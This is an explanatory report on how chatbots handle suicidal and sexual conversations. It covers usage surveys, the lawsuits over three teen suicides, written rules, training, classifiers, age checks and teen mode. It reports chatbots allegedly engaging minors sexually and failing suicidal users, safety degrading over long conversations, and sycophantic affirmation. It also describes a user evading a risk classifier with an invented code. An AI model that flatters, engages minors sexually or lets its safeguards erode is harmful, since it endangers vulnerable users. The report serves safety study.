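# Chatbot safeguards against self-harm and sexual content, and whether they should be voluntary or required by law

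## Who talks to chatbots about suicide and sex, and what went wrong

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a conversation plausibly. People use them for homework, computer code and recipes, and also to talk about things they have told nobody else. Some users are thinking about suicide, and some, including children, want sexual conversation. Companies have built safeguards for both situations. After several deaths, legislators and bereaved parents have asked whether the law should require these safeguards or continue to leave the choice to companies.

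General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, have many uses. Companion chatbots act as a friend, partner or fictional character. Replika offers each user a lasting companion, and Character.AI lets people talk with characters, often ones written by other users. The two types are marketed differently, but their uses overlap, since a person can also treat ChatGPT as a friend. The distinction still matters because some of the first statutes on chatbot safeguards target companion products.

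### What counts as self-harm and as sexual talk

Self-harm is deliberate injury to oneself, with or without the intention to die. Suicidal ideation is thinking about suicide, and suicidal planning is having a method, a time or a place in mind. Clinicians make a similar distinction when they decide how fast to act. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* that an expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology listed acute warning signs that call for immediate help, including threatening suicide and talking or writing about death. Hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep or mood belong to a broader set of signs, for which the advice is to contact a mental health professional.

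These categories sort what people disclose, but they are poor predictors of who will die. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. A chatbot has less information than those staff had, so a safeguard that reacts only to an explicit plan will miss many people in danger.

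Sexual talk also needs to be divided into types. In explicit role-play, the chatbot takes part in a described sexual act, usually as a character. Romantic talk means flirting, declarations of love and playing a boyfriend or girlfriend, without explicit content. Sex education covers factual questions about puberty, contraception, consent or infections. A company could reasonably allow adults all three but a 14-year-old only sex education. A crude filter on sexual words would block sex education along with the rest. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, OpenAI's rules for users under 18 prohibit romantic language and first-person sexual role-play, even when the role-play is not graphic. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families.

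### How many people, and how young

*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) reports that 67% of American children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot, from 58% of those aged 9 to 12 up to 77% of those aged 16 and 17. The figures come from a survey of 1,204 children in March 2026. Common Sense Media's other national survey that year, described in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found a lower figure for the youngest group, a little under half. The gap may come from the wording, since that survey asked about free time and so probably missed some use at school. Even so, it found that 36% of nine-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

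Estimates of how many young people bring their troubles to a chatbot depend a good deal on what researchers ask. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, which would be about 8.2 million people nationally. The question covered advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Nearly the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. A similar survey a year earlier had found that 13.1% used chatbots for mental health advice, according to RAND's announcement of the study, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

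Common Sense Media asked instead whether children had discussed "feelings or personal problems" with AI. Of those who used AI, 37% had, or roughly a third of all the children in the sample. Even among AI users aged 9 to 12, the figure was 29%. The Jed Foundation's *Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that nearly three in five of the more than 5,500 middle and high school students surveyed had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. But the students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled in the suicide-prevention charity's programmes, so they are not a national sample. A stressed student who asks for help with an essay might also well answer yes. One in five is the better figure for how many ask a chatbot for mental health advice, though it is a year old and use had risen by more than 40% in the year before it.

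When Common Sense Media asked children where they would take their feelings or personal problems, 56% said they would choose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. The share who would choose a chatbot was 16% among children who rated their own happiness at six out of ten or lower, compared with 2% among the happiest.

They also tend to keep it to themselves. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63% of those who had taken mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one, though that figure rests on about 190 respondents and could be off by several points. Some adults do the same. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. When a user has told nobody else, the chatbot's reply may be the only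 response they get.

There is less data on sexual and romantic use. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports a 2025 survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. About a third had used one for social interaction and relationships, a category that includes friendship and conversation practice as well as romance and role-play, so the share who sought romance must be smaller. About a third of the companions' teenage users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. In the 2026 census, 57% of AI users had asked about their health or body, rising to 75% at ages 16 and 17. The census did not measure how many of those questions concerned sex, though at that age some surely did. Of the children who used chatbots, 17% had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for someone their age, and only a third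 of those told a trusted adult.

Adults use chatbots for support at least as much. *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, published by Mental Health UK, reports a poll of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom in late 2025. It found that 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, including 64% of those aged 25 to 34. Of these users, 66% had gone to a general-purpose chatbot and 29% to an app made for mental health. Their most common reason was ease of access (41%), while 24% cited long waits for treatment and 24% cited discomfort about talking to friends or family. Mind, another British charity, found in 2026 that three in five of the people who had used chatbots for mental health in the past year did so instead of seeking more formal support. Long waits are common in England, where, by an estimate that Peart and colleagues cite, about 1.7 million people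 were waiting for mental health care in 2025.

### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal talk

All of these surveys ask about distress in general. For suicidal talk in particular, the best-known figure comes from a company's own analysis of its traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts the share of users who, in a given week, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent at around 0.15%. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed more than one billion weekly users. If the share still holds, the sum is

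1,000,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500,000 people a week.

The estimate may no longer hold, because it dates from October 2025 and OpenAI has since changed its models and gained users. The company also warned that the number might change materially as its methods improved. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks. The figure also leaves out people who think about suicide but show no explicit sign of a plan or intent. OpenAI counts them only by message, and about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

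The count is also hard to get right because such users are rare, a problem OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose that 15 in every 10,000 users show signs of planning, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, it will flag about 13 or 14 correctly and 10 wrongly, so a naive count would give 0.23% instead of 0.15%. If the detector wrongly flags five in a thousand, the count rises to about 0.63%, four times the true rate. A detector that misses more people lowers the count. It seems safest to read 1.5 million as an order of magnitude, far more than a few thousand people a week and far fewer than a hundred million.

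### Three deaths

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. She had been talking to characters on Character.AI in the months before. Her parents allege that she repeatedly told one of them she was suicidal, that the service neither pointed her to help nor alerted anyone, and that characters engaged her in sexual conversation.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He too had used Character.AI for months, mostly to talk with a chatbot modelled on a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. His mother alleges that the chatbot drew him into a romantic and sexual relationship, that he became dependent on it, and that it responded badly when he talked about suicide.

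Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, for schoolwork. His parents say the chatbot guided him to the decision, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and has said the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

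These three young people died by suicide, and each had used the chatbot in question heavily for months. All three families sued, alleging that the chatbots' replies contributed to the deaths, which has not been proven. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' cases over teenagers' suicides, but a settlement does not establish cause.

### What the evidence can say about cause

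Cases like these cannot show how often chatbots do harm. A death reaches the newspapers when a family finds the transcripts and decides to speak. Nobody collects the transcripts of people who wrote much the same things to the same chatbot and are still alive, whether or not the chatbot helped them. If roughly 1.5 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, some of them will die by suicide, and a few terrible transcripts are to be expected whether chatbots on balance prevent suicides, cause them or have no effect. A transcript can still establish how a chatbot replied to a particular person, which is enough to show that a safeguard failed. A company does not need to know the national rate of harm before repairing that safeguard.

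Surveys can compare rates between groups, but a single survey cannot show whether AI use or distress came first. The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI for emotional support or companionship had poorer mental health and a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. That history may predate their first chat. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026) that the data leave open whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or students already in distress turn to AI. Common Sense Media's findings on loneliness leave the same question open. It found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest the link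 may run both ways.

At least part of the link between distress and chatbot use surely exists because distressed people turn to chatbots. In the study by McBain and colleagues, young people who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for advice, after adjustment for other characteristics. Chatbot use is unlikely to have led to all of those conversations with physicians.

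Experiments could provide stronger evidence, but the few that exist don't measure suicide. Peart and colleagues describe a four-week randomised study of 981 people in which those who used a chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. Participants chose how much to chat, so this result is still a correlation. A three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults is stronger evidence. Researchers assigned some participants a sycophantic chatbot, designed to agree with and flatter them excessively, and those participants became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. This shows that a chatbot's manner can change whom people rely on, but not that it can contribute to suicide. A trial that tracked suicides would need an enormous number of participants and would face ethical objections.

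### What users themselves report

In a poll for Mental Health UK, 66% of British adults who had used chatbots for their mental health said they found them beneficial. 27% felt less alone, 21% had received useful information about managing suicidal thoughts, including referrals to helplines, and 20% believed a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis. But 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide, 9% said chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as delusions.

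In a sample of 2,000, that 9% is about 67 people and the 20% about 148. Subtracting one from the other would not give a net benefit, because respondents had to guess what would have happened without the chatbot, avoiding a crisis does not cancel out triggering a suicidal thought, and the same person may have reported both. The poll also excludes anyone who died, and the lawsuits leave out people whom chatbots helped. Still, 9% is high for a product that many people use because they already feel unwell, and it contrasts with the 92% of young American respondents who called the chatbot's advice somewhat or very helpful. Researchers at RAND suspect that some of that approval reflects chatbots' tendency to flatter. People may also be judging how they felt just after the conversation. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* found that short-term relief was common but did not consistently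 lead to good experiences over time, and that neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI took the place of care.

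## How a chatbot is made to refuse or redirect

Suppose a man has spent an hour with a chatbot on a job application and then types, "Maybe everyone would be better off if I just went away for good." A good reply would redirect him, which means steering the conversation towards safety or outside help. The chatbot has nothing to refuse, because he hasn't asked for anything. If he had asked how to kill himself, it would need to refuse as well as redirect. Its reply depends on rules and training that the company settled beforehand, and on several pieces of software that process his message within seconds.

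### Written rules

His sentence is an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model must not encourage or enable self-harm. If the context strongly suggests a credible risk, it must also respond to an indirect remark as it would to an open statement of intent. In another example, a user mentions a lost job and unpaid rent, then asks where to buy an everyday object that could be used for self-harm. OpenAI counts simply answering the question as a violation.

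Some replies that redirect the user are also violations. In one example, the model says it is not a therapist and gives a helpline number. In another, it cheerfully tells the person how much they have to live for. The model should acknowledge the person's feelings, offer crisis resources for their country and continue the conversation, without diagnosing them or changing the subject.

The rules on sexual content in that version bar erotica except in appropriate contexts such as science, history or art. The chatbot should respond to a request for an explicit story with a non-explicit one, but it would break the rules by refusing to give a factual answer about what happens during intercourse. The stricter rules for users aged 13 to 17 also call for extra care on self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*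 describes a setting that makes replies more cautious about sexual, romantic or violent role-play.

Each rule has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. Neither users nor the outside developers who build products on OpenAI's models can override the ban on encouraging self-harm or the limits on erotica. The guidance to be supportive is only a default, so a developer can ask for a brisker tone. A developer's product could therefore respond quite coldly to the man's message without breaking a hard rule.

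The rules are also partly aspirational. OpenAI usually writes them to describe how it expects its models to behave within the next three months, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The rules leave out the details of training and some internal policy distinctions, so an outsider can see roughly what the limits are but not exactly how OpenAI sets them. Anthropic's equivalent, a short protocol on suicide and self-harm, is much more general. In it, Anthropic commits to empathy, detection and referral to human help, but gives no sample replies.

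### Training

A language model that has only learned to continue text has no particular tendency to help a despairing person, so companies create that tendency with further training. OpenAI starts with detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and good and bad replies. Clinicians write ideal replies and rate the model's own, and OpenAI trains the model towards the desired behaviour. Anthropic's training includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate replies and makes similar ones more likely. Anthropic decides what counts as appropriate using feedback from people and its own view of the character Claude should have.

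This step uses a large set of example conversations with judgements attached to adjust the model's numerical weights, which changes how likely it is to say one thing rather than another. Training does not install a rule that the software looks up when the man's message arrives. OpenAI's reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer, come somewhat closer to consulting a rule, because the company trains them to apply written safety guidelines in that working. OpenAI reports that these models follow the guidelines more consistently than its quicker chat models do.

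A trained refusal can also be partial. With a method OpenAI calls safe completions, the model learns to give as much help as it safely can, perhaps a general answer without the dangerous detail. A person who asks about a medicine after describing a bad week might get information on its ordinary use and a question about how they are feeling.

OpenAI lists several ways training can fail. It can lag behind a change in the rules or accidentally teach something that contradicts them, and it can never cover every situation that comes up with real users. A model can also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and then fail when the situation changes. For example, a model that has learned to respond to the word "suicide" would do well on many tests but miss a suicidal user who doesn't use the word.

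Clinicians do not always agree on which replies a chatbot should be trained to give. OpenAI found that they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether replies to sensitive messages were desirable. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and showed poor agreement, because they differed over whether safety, engagement or cultural context should come first. Someone at the company has to settle that disagreement, because more training data will not.

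### The system prompt

When the man presses enter, the model receives the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, followed by the conversation so far, including his new message. It then produces a draft reply. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the system prompt includes guidance on sensitive conversations. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, whereas retraining takes far longer, so the prompt is the natural place for a quick fix.

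The system prompt is also a weak place to keep an important safeguard. Its instructions are only part of the text the model processes, and a long conversation can outweigh them. They also apply to only one product. A developer who builds a companion app on the same model writes a different prompt, which may not mention suicide at all. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. It also publishes Claude.ai's system prompts, so outsiders can check what they contain. OpenAI, by contrast, instructs its models to keep the wording of system prompts private by default.

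### Why long conversations weaken the training

In August 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company conceded that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. According to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

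Part of the explanation is that a model's earlier replies become part of its input. The model learned to continue text consistently, so a reply that goes slightly wrong makes the next one more likely to go wrong in the same way. Anthropic uses this effect in a deliberately hard test, in which a newer model must continue real conversations that an older one sometimes handled badly.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the decline in three models whose weights are public. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for something harmful, and a classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%. In the longer runs the simulated user's messages often became milder while the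 replies kept getting worse, which suggests that the accumulated history contributed to the decline. However, the prompts concerned medical advice and weapons, and a relentless adversary is not a good model of somebody in despair. The study supports the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often ChatGPT fails a suicidal user.

A different problem arises when no single message is alarming. A person may mention poor sleep while asking for help with a shopping list, and a missed shift while asking about a recipe. Peart and colleagues found that models did worse when warning signs were scattered through a conversation than when they appeared together. They also cite an experiment in which three assistants intervened appropriately 87.5% of the time when researchers combined a user's messages into one prompt, but only 50% when the messages arrived over five turns.

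Ordinary memory does not fix this, because a chatbot may remember a user's nickname and favourite films, and so sound more like a friend, but not the remark that should have caused concern. OpenAI therefore built a separate record. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a dedicated model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If the man had talked about dying last week, the model would receive that context along with his remark today.

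OpenAI scored the summaries at 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but an incorrect note could still affect a later chat. It also reported that its 2026 updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company had already claimed over 95% reliability in long conversations in October 2025. A rate that high cannot rise by half, so the later test must have been harder. Without the starting figure, readers cannot tell whether safe replies rose from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

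Training on people's preferences also makes chatbots agreeable, because people tend to prefer replies that take their side. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 11 models whose replies affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human replies did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating others. Such affirmation is dangerous when a user is arguing that nobody would miss them.

Companies can train a model to push back, but users may find the model cold. Anthropic gave three of its late-2025 models older conversations in which Claude might have been flattering the user. Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of them and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Some of the conversations needed no correction, so the ideal score was below 100%. Anthropic attributes the gap to how it trained the two models. It emphasised pushback in Haiku, which testers sometimes found excessive, and reduced it in Opus.

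A companion chatbot's persona also makes it harder to redirect users. The system prompt may describe a devoted girlfriend or a brooding prince, and a model that follows instructions well will stay in character. Referring a user to a helpline means breaking character, perhaps after months of the user encouraging the role-play. Role-play also makes risk harder to detect, because a line about dying may be part of the story. This argument is based more on how the systems work than on measurement, but it gives a reason to expect companion products to need stronger safeguards than a homework helper built on the same model.

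### Classifiers around the model

Because the model can fail in these ways, companies put other software around it. A classifier is a separate model that scores a message, a draft reply or a whole conversation, for example by estimating the probability of suicide risk. A score above a set threshold triggers an action. Claude.ai has a classifier that scans active conversations for possible suicidal ideation and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's classifiers also check replies, and ChatGPT automatically blocks those that violate its safety training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who have not logged in.

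Input and output checks catch different mistakes. An input classifier might flag the man's remark, but it would take an output classifier to catch a dangerous answer to a harmless-looking question. Both can misjudge severity. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that some content had slipped through, usually because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

The best public evidence of how a safety classifier and a chat model work together comes from Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Ash's maker, audited 20,000 real conversations. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed, and the chat model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and degrees of danger, and later messages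 in that code did not trigger the classifier.

Layers help most when they fail on different messages. If the model and the classifier each miss 10% of people at risk, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If the same oblique phrasing causes both to miss the same people, the figure could be as high as 10%. The Ash result is encouraging on this point, though Ash's model was trained for therapy-like talk and its users expect it.

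Anthropic's protocol describes detection only for its consumer application and gives no thresholds or error rates. OpenAI's accounts of its safeguards also omit these figures. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how many people in danger these classifiers miss, or how many others they flag by mistake.

### Another model, a fixed message or a human reviewer

Once a classifier flags a user's conversation, the company can hand it to a different model. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would route chats with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Routing depends on accurate detection, and the new model writes its reply from the same conversation history. It may also write in a noticeably different voice, which a user attached to the old model could take as rejection.

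A fixed message avoids the uncertainty of generated text. Claude.ai shows a banner that leads to helplines from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a checked directory covering more than 170 countries. Anthropic also offers a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments of suicidal thinking. The banner appears even if the model's reply is poor, and it cannot contain a made-up telephone number. But everyone sees the same banner, and people who see it repeatedly may stop reading it.

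In a few cases the flag goes to a person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how this works for adults who have nominated a friend or relative. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, ideally in under an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact gets a brief message that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. OpenAI does not publish the score at which a case goes to reviewers, or how often they dismiss a case.

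The feature can help the man only if he set it up earlier and his contact accepted. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the setup may be hard for someone already in crisis. An hour is also a long time in an emergency, and reviewers know only what the user typed.

### What a flag can justify

How strongly a company should respond to a flag depends on how often flags are right. Suppose that 0.15% of 1,000,000 users, or 1,500 people, are at risk, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These error rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a real classifier.

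- Correct flags: 1,500 × 0.95 = 1,425
- Wrong flags: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
- Share of flags that are correct: 1,425 ÷ (1,425 + 9,985) = 12.5%

Only about one flag in eight is correct, because so few users are at risk. That rarity also makes OpenAI's weekly count uncertain. A flag is still informative, since it raises the chance that a user is at risk from 0.15% to 12.5%.

The Ash audit suggests that the invented numbers are plausible. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 random conversations. A language model used to spot risk had flagged 11 of them, including all six that the clinicians confirmed. It wrongly flagged five of the other 594, or 0.84%. More than half its flags were correct, but 1% of those conversations involved suicide or self-harm. If only 0.15% had, and the error rates were the same, only about 15% of its flags would be correct. These figures are uncertain because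 the audit had only six confirmed cases.

A company can raise the threshold or have people check the flags. In the table below, the strict classifier catches 70% of those at risk and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The reviewers in the last row check everything the sensitive classifier flags, uphold 80% of the correct flags and dismiss 90% of the wrong ones. These rates are invented too.

| Method | Correct flags | Wrong flags | At-risk users missed | Share correct |
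|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive classifier | 1,425 | 9,985 | 75 | 12% |
| Strict classifier | 1,050 | about 1,000 | 450 | 51% |
| Sensitive classifier, then reviewers | 1,140 | about 1,000 | 360 | 53% |

Human review performs slightly better, but the reviewers have to read 11,410 conversations. For a service with a billion weekly users, that would be 11.4 million a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 24,000 people working full time. A small team that aims to respond within an hour can read only a small fraction of what a sensitive classifier would flag, so conversations must be filtered strictly before review, and more people will be missed.

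The right threshold for flagging someone depends on what action the flag triggers. The sensitive classifier makes seven wrong flags for every correct one, so an action does more good than harm only if it helps a person at risk more than seven times as much as it hurts a person flagged by mistake. A gentle question or a helpline banner easily meets that test, because the person flagged by mistake loses only a few seconds and may well be unhappy enough to welcome it. For these responses, missing someone at risk is worse than flagging someone by mistake, so a low threshold makes sense.

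An alert to a parent is harder to judge. It may reach the one adult who can help, but it may also reveal a secret to a parent who reacts badly or is part of the trouble. OpenAI has said that it would rather raise some false alarms with parents than stay silent, and its reviewers check cases before an alert goes out. That preference seems defensible if half the alerts are correct, but much less so if only one in eight is.

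Sending the police requires far better evidence still. Nearly all the people whom the classifier correctly flags in a given week would survive that week without a visit, and a visit does not reliably save the others, so the chance of saving a life does not justify an unlimited number of unnecessary visits. A visit can also frighten or endanger the person it is meant to protect. Users who have told nobody else could stop confiding in a chatbot if they know it might call the police, whether or not they would ever be flagged.

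OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives an imminent and credible risk of harm to others as the ground for notifying the police. In 2025 the company was considering an exception for teenagers and working out when to contact emergency services if a young user's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

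## How companies identify minors and alert parents

Stricter rules for teenagers and alerts to their parents work only if the company can tell which users are teenagers. Anyone can open a ChatGPT account by typing in a date of birth, and a 13-year-old who types the wrong year starts out with the adult version. Methods of establishing a user's age are called age assurance. Character.AI, which removed minors from its open-ended chats in 2025, also depends on these methods, because a ban keeps out only the minors the company identifies.

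### Four ways to establish an age

The simplest method is self-declaration, in which users enter their date of birth. The privacy objection to it is weak because it collects very little personal data. Almost all of its errors make users seem older than they are, because children may have reasons to overstate their age and adults have few to understate theirs. Outsiders don't know how many children overstate their age on ChatGPT. When testers opened accounts for *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT never asked them to prove the age they had entered.

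Age prediction is meant to identify children who lie about their age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its model uses how long the account has existed, when the person is active, patterns of use over time and the stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. A user who asks about algebra homework at four in the afternoon and is inactive during school hours looks young, but a maths teacher might show the same pattern.

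OpenAI has not published error rates for this model, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that rate would misclassify 12 million of them. The true number is probably lower, since teenagers who give their real age get the teen settings anyway, and the model may have improved. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

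No comparable figure exists for adults the model mistakes for minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes some who got stuck in teen mode. If about 900 million of ChatGPT's weekly users are adults, each percentage point of error affects about nine million people. OpenAI can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a single accuracy figure would be of little use.

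The two mistakes also have different consequences. An adult wrongly placed in teen mode loses some role-play and graphic content but can get it back by proving their age, while a minor placed in adult mode loses the teen protections and may not want them back. If the minor's account is linked to a parent's, parental controls and alerts also stop when ChatGPT wrongly concludes that the teenager has turned 18. The parent is notified but cannot correct the mistake, because only the teenager can complete the age check, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. It therefore makes sense to accept many misplaced adults in order to misplace fewer minors. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) accepts this principle and puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict.

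The privacy objection to age prediction is that, to find children, the company profiles everyone, including adults who talk about their health or marriage. The best reply is that the company already holds this data and that demanding a passport from every user would be worse. But users who object to the profiling can stop it only by verifying their age, and not every account has that option.

Persona, an outside company, verifies users' ages for OpenAI through facial age estimation, an identity document or both, depending on the country. For facial estimation, the user takes a live selfie and software estimates their age from it. OpenAI's help article gives no error rate for this check. If estimates scattered around the true age with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, a figure invented for illustration, someone aged 17 and a half would pass as 18 about 42% of the time, and someone who had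 just turned 14 about 5%. Requiring an estimated age of at least 21 would cut those rates to 8% and well under 1%, but it would also reject 58% of people aged 20 and a half, who would then need a document.

An identity document shows an exact date of birth, and Persona compares its photo with a selfie, which makes it harder for a minor to use an older brother's licence. The help article gives no error rate for this check either. A minor who passes with a forged document or a lookalike's gets the adult version. Adults wrongly treated as minors are mostly those who have no suitable document or whose photo fails to match.

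Users have stronger privacy reasons to resist these checks, since they cannot change their faces after a leak and a chatbot account may hold very intimate conversations. OpenAI responds that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. This reduces the risk, but an image can still leak within those seven days. An adult who refuses can stay in teen mode, which seems tolerable unless the law or the company starts to require age checks for many more features.

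### What changes on a teenager's account

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a new teen mode on 18 August. The mode is a collection of settings, instructions and classifiers, not a separate app. ChatGPT turns it on when a user gives an age from 13 to 17 or an age-prediction model estimates that they are under 18.

The "Reduce sensitive content" setting covers role-play, gore, dangerous viral challenges and extreme beauty standards. The teenager cannot turn it off, though a linked parent may be able to. Under OpenAI's behaviour rules for under-18s, which go beyond the ban on romantic and sexual role-play, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence, imply that it has feelings or consciousness, or help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

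OpenAI also builds these rules into training. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on all six of the company's tests for under-18s, which include self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases and cautions that the scores do not estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

The measures described so far apply whether or not a parent is involved, but alerts require a link between the teenager's account and a parent's. Either person can send the invitation, and either can end the link at any time, though the parent is notified if the teenager ends it. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a linked parent can block ChatGPT at set hours and switch off features such as voice and image generation, but cannot read the teenager's conversations.

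Alerts to parents are on by default once the accounts are linked. They cover serious self-harm concerns, signs of disordered eating, and the permanent closure of the teenager's account over violence. As with alerts to an adult's trusted contact, reviewers check a flagged conversation first, and the alert doesn't include the chat. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, says in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that full-time employees review all flagged content and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the teenager's message.

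That would be a large improvement, because Common Sense Media (2025) found that alerts frequently arrived more than 24 hours late. But the feature does not help a teenager whose parents never link an account, and Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told Engadget that most parents do not use such tools. He would rather have the most protective settings on by default and let parents loosen them.

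### Common Sense Media's test

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts from 13 July to 17 August 2026. After the launch, it ran the same prompts again from 25 August to 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests showed that the new features worked.

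For the crisis test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts in advance and marked 201 as warranting a crisis resource. Testers sent those 201 from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's, and recorded whether each reply named a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource. After the launch, 74% of ChatGPT's replies named at least one of these, compared with 77% before. With 201 prompts, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

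The fall in hotline referrals, from 33% to 23%, is harder to dismiss. It also varied a great deal by topic.

| Topic of prompt | Replies naming a hotline, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

In both periods, 88% of ChatGPT's replies about suicide and self-harm offered some resource. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a standard of at least 95%, on the ground that a single miss can be fatal. ChatGPT also fell short of that standard on eating disorders and on psychosis and mania.

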